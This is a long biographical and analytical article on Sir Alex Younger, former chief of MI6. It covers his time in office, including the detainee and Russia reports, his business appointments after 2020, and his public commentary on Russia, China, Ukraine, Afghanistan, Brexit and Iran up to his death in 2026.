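Younger said that bulk data and modern analytics "make the modern world transparent", and that this transparency had contributed to the GRU's embarrassment after Salisbury. British police published photographs of the two main suspects in September 2018, with the aliases on their passports. Within about five weeks the investigative group Bellingcat and its Russian partner, The Insider, had identified them as Anatoliy Chepiga and Alexander Mishkin. Much of the material came from leaked Russian databases. The passport files contained no trace of either alias before 2009 and were marked with instructions not to give out information. The two passport numbers were only a few digits apart. In another search, Bellingcat found 305 people who had registered cars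 at the address of a GRU unit.

Some of this was carelessness, and Russia's black market in official records made it worse. British officers may be harder to expose through British records, but they work in countries whose governments hold the border data and do not need to buy it. Younger therefore had good reason to treat the GRU's humiliation as a warning as well as a victory.

### Artificial intelligence and human agents

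Younger argued that human intelligence would become more important in a more complex world, even though data makes it harder to meet agents safely. "Even in an era of artificial intelligence you need human intelligence", he said, because every government needs to know what people abroad want and plan to do.

This argument is plausible up to a point. Computers can find patterns in what people have done, but a leader who has not yet decided, or who has told only two colleagues, may leave nothing for them to find. An agent in the room could still know what the leader was thinking. However, the head of a human intelligence service was always likely to say this, and the argument shows only that agents would remain useful. It does not show that they would become *more* important, because he did not explain why machines could not take over a growing share of the work of judging intentions.

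In February 2019, Younger told journalists at the Munich Security Conference that the threats facing Britain included an "arms race" in AI and quantum computing, according to Homeland Security Today.

His successors have kept to his position. Moore argued in a 2023 speech in Prague that AI would make well-placed human agents more valuable. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, Metreweli said she wants officers who are "fluent in technology", but she put "the exercise of human agency" at the centre, as The National (2025) reported.

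### Recruiting against the Bond image

Younger needed recruits. In December 2016 the three agencies were planning to hire an extra 2,000 people between them, according to Chatham House's *How to recruit a spook* (2016). He thought a popular idea of the typical spy was putting off good candidates.

He was "conflicted" about James Bond. The films had given SIS a brand that foreign services envied, and he joked that few people refused a lunch invitation from C. But he said Bond would "have to change his ways" to get a job. In an interview for the Black History Month website that October, Younger objected mainly on ethical grounds, saying recruits needed a strong ethical core, The New Zealand Herald reported. The Asian Age's *Spectre* reported that he also wanted to end the myth that the work was "all about having studied at Oxford or Cambridge" or being good at hand-to-hand combat. In January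 2017 he told the Women in IT awards that "the real-life Q is a woman", referring to the films' head of gadgets, according to the University of Greenwich's *Real-life ‘James Bond Q’ is a woman, MI6 reveals* (2017).

In the podcast that Dunton reported, Younger said he wanted officers with empathy, curiosity about the world and a "developed moral literacy", since they often have to make difficult decisions alone and far from home. At St Andrews he argued that people from different backgrounds would bring different approaches to hard problems, and said he worried most about failing to use the talent available.

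Women and ethnic minorities were underrepresented in the agencies' senior posts. In 2013/14, just before Younger took over, women made up 37% of the three agencies' staff and 19% of their senior staff, compared with 53% and 38% in the civil service as a whole, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Women in the UK Intelligence Community* (2015). The committee returned to the subject in July 2018, and The Independent's *MI5 and MI6 have 'glaring lack' of ethnic minority and female staff* reported that women held 31% of senior posts in MI5 and around 25% across the other agencies and the rest of the intelligence community. Only GCHQ had any black or Asian staff at that level, so SIS had none.

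The 25% figure covers other organisations as well as SIS, so it does not show how much SIS itself had improved. The committee also complained that the workforce data was not robust enough. But its chair, Dominic Grieve, praised recent progress on gender, noting that SIS had made The Times's list of the top 50 employers for women that year, according to Civil Service World's *MPs criticise ‘glaring lack’ of senior BAME staff in intelligence services*.

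These numbers are a poor measure of the recruitment campaign, because somebody who joined in 2016 was unlikely to have reached a senior grade by 2018. Metreweli, the first woman to lead SIS, had joined in 1999. The number of women in senior grades reflects hiring from long before Younger became chief and promotion decisions, some of which were his.

### Detainees after 2001

The most serious criticism of SIS during his tenure mainly concerned events before he became chief. In June 2018 the ISC published two reports on the mistreatment of detainees and on rendition, which means moving suspects between countries outside normal legal process. After the 11 September attacks, the United States held some terrorism suspects in secret and sent others to countries that tortured prisoners. The committee investigated what British personnel had known and done.

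Working largely from official documents, the committee counted 13 incidents in which British personnel had witnessed mistreatment. In 232 cases they continued to supply questions or intelligence to a foreign service after they knew or suspected mistreatment. In 198 they received intelligence from detainees when they knew of mistreatment or, in the committee's view, should have suspected it. The committee found no evidence that the agencies had a deliberate policy of overlooking what the Americans were doing. But the government would not let it question officers who had been junior at the time, and the committee ended the inquiry early because it did not think it could do the job properly without their evidence.

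In his answer at St Andrews, Younger said he was proud of the "profound impulse to step forward into the line of danger" after the attacks. He accepted that SIS had sent some officers into a situation "for which they were not fully prepared", and that it had taken too long to put this right. He said the report had "made hard reading", but that the service now had better training and guidance and stronger oversight.

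Serving chiefs rarely admit this much in public. Still, "not fully prepared" mildly describes what the committee found. It explains mistakes in the first confused months far better than it explains hundreds of cases over several years, many of them involving people who already knew or suspected that something was wrong. His admission that SIS was slow to act is closer to the real criticism.

These figures come from a report covering 2001 to 2010, before Younger became chief, but he was a head of station for part of that period and ran counter-terrorism from 2009. The committee's totals cover all British personnel and do not identify individual officers, so they do not show what he did himself.

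The committee's other report covered later and current policy, including years when Younger was chief, so he had more responsibility there. In 2019 the government replaced its guidance on dealing with detainees held by other countries, with effect from January 2020. It also decided against a judge-led inquiry, which could have heard from the officers the committee never questioned. Ministers made that decision, but it meant that Younger's promise to "learn the lessons" was based on an incomplete account of what had happened.

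### Terrorism or Russia

The ISC's Russia report, published in July 2020, concerned Younger's own decisions much more directly. The committee accepted that the agencies had been under great pressure since 2001 and had limited resources, but it concluded that until recently the government had "badly underestimated" the Russian threat and the response it required.

The Financial Times put a version of this criticism to Younger in September, as he was leaving office, asking whether Britain had wrongly put terrorism ahead of Russia and China. He defended the choice, saying that terrorism was such a gross violation of social norms that the government was right to have a very low tolerance for the instability it caused. He called the destruction of Islamic State's caliphate a "high point", but warned that terrorism had since become more spontaneous and was still lethal.

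There were good reasons to put terrorism first. Terrorists killed 36 people in Britain in 2017, and a government that had moved officers away from counter-terrorism shortly beforehand would have found it very hard to explain why. Ministers also set SIS's tasks, so the service does not choose its priorities alone. But the same reasoning would justify putting terrorism first in almost any year. Agents inside a foreign government can take many years to find and recruit, so a service that waits until a hostile state becomes the urgent problem will have started too late. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the committee's criticism look stronger than it had in 2020.

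Younger could fairly say that he had given a public warning in 2016, when he spoke of a "fundamental threat to our sovereignty" less than six months after the Brexit referendum. The Russia report shows how little the government did with warnings of that kind. Four years later, the committee found that nobody had produced an assessment of whether Russia had tried to interfere in the referendum, and it described the defence of British democracy as a "hot potato" that no organisation wanted to own. Most of this work was for MI5 and domestic departments, so the failure was not mainly SIS's. But it was the sort of gap between institutions that Younger had described at St Andrews, and the Fusion Doctrine had not closed it.

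He told the Financial Times that the West should defend itself against Russian disinformation without exaggerating it. He called the attacks "relatively crude and unsophisticated" and said that treating them as more powerful than they were would only "magnify the effect". His tone was calmer than in his 2016 speech, though the two positions are compatible if the danger lay mainly in the divisions that Russia was exploiting.

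## Business posts, public roles and commentary after 2020

Younger was 57 when he left SIS. He told The Record in 2021 that he loved "the idea of being a private citizen", partly because he could be more open about what he thought. Over the next five and a half years he worked for a bank and several technology companies, and gave far more interviews than he had as chief. He often commented in public on dangers that his employers sold advice about.

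### What ACOBA could do

For two years after leaving office, senior officials had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) about new outside jobs. The committee asked whether a job might look like a reward for past favours, whether the official held information that would give the employer an unfair advantage, and whether the employer could exploit the official's contacts in government. It could propose conditions or a longer wait, or advise that a job was unsuitable. Government rules required former officials to follow the advice, but ACOBA had no power to punish anyone who ignored it.

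It also relied on other people for its facts. Younger described each job and his past dealings with the company, and his account was checked by the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and SIS, which he had run nine months earlier. They confirmed his account every time and had no concerns.

ACOBA cleared all four posts he asked about, with conditions. He could never use official information that was not public. Until the end of September 2022, he also could not lobby the British government for an employer, use his official contacts on the employer's behalf, or advise it on bids and contracts connected with the government's work.

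### The posts

Goldman Sachs International hired him to advise the bank and its clients on geopolitics, international risk and cyber security. ACOBA wrote to him in June 2021 and he started in July, according to ACOBA's *Younger, Alexander*. The committee worried that he might appear to offer "the inside track" on investments, and it did not know who the clients would be. ACOBA's *Advice letter* on the post therefore added a two-year ban on advising about any policy or operation he had been responsible for as chief.

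He also set up his own consultancy, the Safa Partnership, in 2021. ACOBA saw the consultancy's broad field ("geo-political risk, cyber and digital leadership") as a risk. In its *Advice letter* on Safa, the committee told him to clear every commission separately and not to use contacts in other governments and organisations to win business.

One of those commissions was a non-executive seat on the board of Recorded Future, an American company that collects, analyses and sells information about cyber attacks and other threats. ACOBA's *Advice letter* on this role repeated the Safa conditions. The committee mainly worried that he could give the company unfair insight into the technology sector. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2021) dates the advice to August 2021. The Record, which Recorded Future owns, announced his appointment the same year, though the exact month is uncertain.

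Recorded Future's *Remembering Sir Alex Younger* recalls him joking during Covid that it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission. It says a "significantly more complicated restriction" delayed his joining the board until "the previous method" solved it. The restriction could have been ACOBA's process or something else. An affectionate joke is poor evidence that he broke any rule, and ACOBA described the seat as one he wished to take up, not one he already held.

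The last of the four was Vega Cyber Associates, a start-up in which he became a partner in August 2021. It planned to advise senior leaders, initially in continental Europe, on resisting ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organisation's data or disrupt its systems until it pays. His partners were Urs Rohner, the former chairman of Credit Suisse, Sadie Creese, a professor of cyber security at Oxford, and Martin Clements, a former government colleague. As with Goldman Sachs, ACOBA was worried about unknown clients and imposed the same extra ban, according to its *Advice letter* on Vega. Younger pointed out that GCHQ, not he, had led the government's work on cyber.

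Younger also became a trustee of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, in December 2020. In January 2025, after the two-year period had ended, he joined the advisory board of Datenna, a Dutch company that uses public Chinese-language records to trace links between Chinese companies, the state and the military. The company wanted his help with strategy, partnerships and expansion abroad (Datenna, 2025).

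### Should a former spy chief work for a bank?

The objection to such jobs is that a bank pays a former chief of SIS for his opinion of foreign governments after he has spent years reading secrets about them. Even if he never repeats a secret, what he has read may affect which risks he takes seriously, and the bank's rivals cannot buy the same advice.

ACOBA replied that Younger had not met Goldman Sachs in office and that SIS had no relationship with it, so the job could not be a reward. It added that nine months had passed and that the Official Secrets Act still applied to him. The committee saw nothing improper in selling the "generic skills and experience" of a government career. Dunton (2021), in *Goldmanfinger*, reported both the worry about unfair advantage and these reasons for clearing him. The committee also said it took no view on whether the job was otherwise appropriate for a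 former chief.

The point about rewards is convincing, but the one about information is weaker. A secret report on how a foreign leader thinks can stay useful for years, and nobody outside a client meeting could tell whether Younger was using one. The ban therefore depended almost entirely on his honesty. There is no evidence that he broke it, but evidence of a breach would be very hard to find.

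Outsiders could not follow the arrangements closely either. ACOBA published its Goldman Sachs letter in August 2021, but added the other three to its page only in June 2023, after most of the conditions had expired.

The companies also gained the use of his old title, which no condition prevented. ThePrint carried a press release for Recorded Future's services to governments that quoted "Sir Alex Younger, Former Chief of MI6" on the value of alliances and praised the company. Datenna announced his appointment on 20 January 2025. The next day he told a parliamentary committee that keeping a technological edge over autocracies would decide Britain's security, and the chair introduced him only as a former chief. He had been making that argument since 2020, so it did not come from Datenna, but the MPs would have benefited from knowing about the job.

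### Afghanistan

Younger's angriest comments were about Afghanistan, where he had once led SIS's work. In October 2020, ten months before the Taliban took Kabul, he told Time that the war had to end in dialogue, but that the Taliban needed to understand how much Afghans' expectations, particularly women's, had changed.

In his 2021 interview with CTC Sentinel, Younger blamed the outcome in Afghanistan on "unforgivable unforced errors" by two American presidents. Donald Trump had dropped political conditions for the withdrawal and made a deal that protected Americans while leaving the Taliban free to attack Afghans. Joe Biden had then abruptly removed the support the Afghan army relied on, in the middle of the fighting season. Younger thought the West could have kept a fairly small force there for much longer as a bargaining chip, though he did not believe that soldiers could settle the conflict.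 But the Taliban had largely spared foreign troops because those troops were leaving, so it is doubtful that they would have continued to tolerate such a force.

His predictions had mixed results. The expectations of Afghan women did not restrain the Taliban, who barred girls from secondary schools and later women from universities. He guessed that the Taliban would hesitate to host al-Qaeda again after what happened in 2001, but warned that they might. They seem to have hesitated little, since an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in Kabul in July 2022, although no attack like that of 2001 followed. He came closest to being right about Pakistan. He said a radical Islamist government next door would make Pakistan's own Pashtun militants almost impossible to control, and by October 2025 Pakistani and Taliban forces were fighting each other on the border.

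### China

In September 2020 Younger told the Financial Times that China and the West would keep moving apart in ideology but would still have to coexist. A few weeks later he told Time that he expected the Communist Party to rely more on nationalism to justify its rule as China's growth slowed, so greater wealth would not make the country more liberal. He wanted "rules of coexistence, even when there is no love and precious little trust", and thought that shared global problems could force both sides to cooperate. He told The Record that these problems included pandemics and climate change.

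Younger considered China's theft of commercial secrets more dangerous in the long run than its political spying, because it eroded the West's lead in technology. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon and three other objects, he told the BBC that Britain must "wake up" to China and that Western countries were "under full press of Chinese espionage", as Homeland Security Today reported. American officials soon concluded that the other three objects were probably harmless, but his wider argument did not depend on the incident.

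In the Financial Times podcast *Can Britain's ties with the US survive a second Trump presidency?* (2024), Younger said he had been involved in the decision to exclude Huawei from Britain's 5G network and still thought it correct. He complained that Western governments had decided what they did not want without building an alternative, and joked that bad phone reception in London was one result.

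Britain has since moved closer to the coexistence he recommended than to the alarm he expressed in his 2023 interview. In her first speech as chief of SIS, in December 2025, Metreweli said very little about China while the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, was trying to arrange a visit to Beijing, according to Briefly's *Britain caught in space between peace and war*. It is unclear whether the two governments have agreed any real rules.

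### Russia and hybrid attack

On leaving office, Younger told the Financial Times that the West should resist Russian disinformation without exaggerating its power, and he kept to that view. In 2021 he told The Record that the problem had "arguably got worse" since his 2016 speech, and confirmed that he had been talking about Russia in that speech. He added that Russian disinformation was not an existential risk, but that an overreaction to it could be.

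Younger gave his fullest account of the hybrid threat on 21 January 2025, in evidence to MPs for the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Defence in the Grey Zone* (2025). He described it as "our boundaries and our values being used against us". He had made the point about boundaries in his St Andrews speech, but now said more about values. He argued that lies harm a democracy more than an autocracy, because voters need to share some basic facts, while an autocrat can announce what is true. Hybrid attack was not new, he said, but a country that runs on computer networks offers many more places to attack.

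He said that Russia's leaders believe they are at war with the West and act accordingly, while China's do not. He saw the full range of China's methods mainly in its campaign against Taiwan. When Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative MP, asked whether Britain had neglected Russia, Younger said that the priority given to terrorism had "diluted the capacity" to deal with hostile states, and that one could argue this priority had gone too far. He also said Britain had treated Russian assassinations on its soil essentially as crimes, and had arguably taken until the invasion of Ukraine to see them as part of a wider Russian campaign. In 2020 he had defended putting terrorism first. His evidence to the MPs was more candid and amounts to a partial admission about his own years as chief.

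His advice began with Ukraine. He said that if Britain "flaked" on it, Russian sabotage and subversion would get worse because Vladimir Putin would conclude that they had worked. Mike Martin, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether Britain should go on the offensive and turn off the lights in Moscow. Younger answered that the maxim in his day had been "to beat the Russians, not be the Russians". He was willing to punish Russia, including through cyber operations, but doubted that much would work on a leader who did not answer to his own people.

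At home, he wanted a National Security Council that could make decisions across departments quickly. He had admired the council David Cameron created and thought it had not survived in that form. He disliked having "a ministry for war and a ministry for peace", with the Ministry of Defence handling hard power and the Foreign Office soft power. He thought Britain needed spare capacity in undersea cables and supply chains, so that a single attack could not do catastrophic damage. He said it should also improve its cyber defences before trying to deter anyone, because doing otherwise would be like buying forwards and sacking the goalkeeper. He also wanted schools to teach children to question what they read.

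Much of this is sensible. He admitted that resilience costs money but did not say how much, or what the government should cut to pay for it. He also saw "a strong argument" for seizing Russia's frozen assets, not just the interest on them. In December 2025, European leaders chose instead to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine.

Younger said that, as far as he knew, Russian disinformation had not changed an election result in any major democracy in 2024, though he named Georgia as a possible case and called events in Romania "startling". Romania's constitutional court had annulled the first round of a presidential election after evidence of foreign interference, and voters elected a pro-European president in the re-run in May 2025. Moldova, which he had called Putin's obvious next target if Ukraine failed, kept its pro-European government that September. Both results fit his claim that Russian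 operations achieve much less than Moscow wants.

Younger said little about AI after 2020. He listed it among the technologies the West must master, and told the MPs that generative AI could produce disinformation "at an industrial scale" and that the armed forces needed more skilled people to get the most from AI.

### Ukraine

The Herald's obituary reports a belief that Younger persuaded Boris Johnson to act on Ukraine after Russia invaded in February 2022. Younger may well have spoken to Johnson, but no better source supports the claim. Younger had been out of office for 17 months by then, and Moore was the chief advising Johnson. The obituary is also unreliable about Younger's earlier career.

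Younger told The Cipher Brief in January 2025 that British and American intelligence had correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but had wrongly assumed that the Russian army was good because it looked good on parade. He said corruption had badly weakened it.

By then he expected Ukraine to lose territory in any settlement. He cared more about whether the rest of the country could remain independent and arm itself, because he thought Putin's war was about "sovereignty", not land. He did not expect Ukraine to join NATO, and suggested military support similar to what the United States gives Israel.

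### Brexit and British influence

On 3 July 2024, the day before the general election, Younger spoke to ITV News (*Former MI6 chief*, 2024) about the burdens the next prime minister would face, such as writing orders for Britain's nuclear submarines in case an attack destroys the country. He also said Britain had become "irrelevant" since Brexit.

He gave the Financial Times a more careful version that November. He argued that autocrats fear alliances, so Britain had pleased them by leaving one. He admitted that he did not think he had ever seen an intelligence report to that effect, but found it "blindingly obvious". His judgement deserves some weight because he had studied Putin's government for years, but it was an opinion, not a finding. He accepted that the wish for a smaller state and a more independent Britain was legitimate, but objected that the Leave campaign had hidden the costs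 and had no plan.

Younger's word "irrelevant" was too strong. In the same podcast he said Britain had a disproportionate capacity to influence what happened in Ukraine, and in 2025 Britain and France led the planning for a European force there. His milder claim, that Brexit reduced Britain's influence, has more support. Radio Royal reported that in June 2026 the Attorney General, Lord Hermer, was preparing to say Brexit had damaged the country's standing, and that Britain and the European Union had a second summit planned for July. Hermer belonged to a government that wanted closer ties with Europe.

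### "Strong men and deals"

Younger used two conferences to explain what he thought was happening in the world. At Yalta in 1945, the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the affairs of smaller countries. At Helsinki in 1975, 35 states, large and small, accepted each other's sovereignty and borders. Younger called Trump "a Yalta man through and through". He told the Financial Times that Britain had once been happy with the Yalta approach, but that its recent prosperity depended on the Helsinki principles.

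In February 2025 Younger told BBC Newsnight that "strong men and deals", rather than rules and institutions, would now determine international relations, according to Defence Connect's *‘Adapt or die’, warns former MI6 chief*. Later events mostly bore this out. By December, *The new rules of diplomacy* (Westcott, 2025) was offering diplomats a guide to surviving an era of hard power. In January 2026 American forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, from Caracas. A lecture published by the Global Strategy Forum the next month described the triumphalism that followed in Washington.

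But strong men have struggled to make some deals. The Standard reported that in July 2026 Starmer was still telling the BBC that Britain needed to help find "a lasting solution" in Ukraine. Younger's comparison with Yalta understates the ability of smaller countries to refuse what larger ones have arranged for them.

Younger thought Europe could manage with less American help. Its economy was ten times the size of Russia's, and in November 2024 he said nobody would have to give up a Netflix subscription to pay for rearmament. He sounded less relaxed five months later, when he said in a broadcast for The Independent that Britain had "disarmed militarily" and that the public had come to watch the army like the England football team. He partly blamed "wars of choice", which he said had made people cynical about defending the country together. Kiley (2025), in *‘We can’t sit back and watch’*,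 reported this as a call for "a form of national service", but Younger's own words were vaguer. He said he had "no idea" whether conscription worked, and he wanted a broader conception of the reserves.

NATO's members agreed in June 2025 to spend 5 per cent of their national income on defence and related security by 2035. The agreement supports Younger's belief that Europe could organise itself, but it will be expensive for taxpayers.

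### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In March Younger told Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, that the United States had "underestimated the task" and Iran now had "the upper hand", according to Middle East Eye's *Former head of UK's MI6 says Iran has 'upper hand'* (2026). Iran had dispersed its weapons the previous June and let local commanders decide when to fire them, so bombing the leadership did not stop the shooting. It could also threaten the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil passes, making the war expensive for everybody. Iran's rulers were fighting for survival, while the United States had chosen the war and could tire of it.

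Ynet quoted Younger as saying he "did not shed a tear" over Khamenei. He also said the Iranian regime's forces had machine-gunned 10,000 protesters in January. Human rights groups gave a figure of at least 7,000.

His judgement about the regime's resilience held up for the rest of his life. At the end of May, One Decision's *Losing Sight of Iran’s Revolutionary Character Has Cost the West* (2026) noted that the collapse and uprising the West had expected had not happened. Whether Iran had the upper hand is more debatable, since it had lost much of its leadership and been bombed for weeks. In his last months Younger also briefed thousands of Recorded Future's clients on Iran.

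Younger died on 2 June 2026, aged 62. Starmer, in *PM tribute to Sir Alex Younger*, praised his "utmost dedication" to public life and to protecting the country. Wellington (2026), in *Sir Alex Younger KCMG*, credited him with shaping RUSI's research and with constant enthusiasm for adopting AI and other new technologies early. Recorded Future remembered his belief that teamwork was the West's unique strength, and his willingness to raise his hand at his first board meeting and ask what annualised revenue was.
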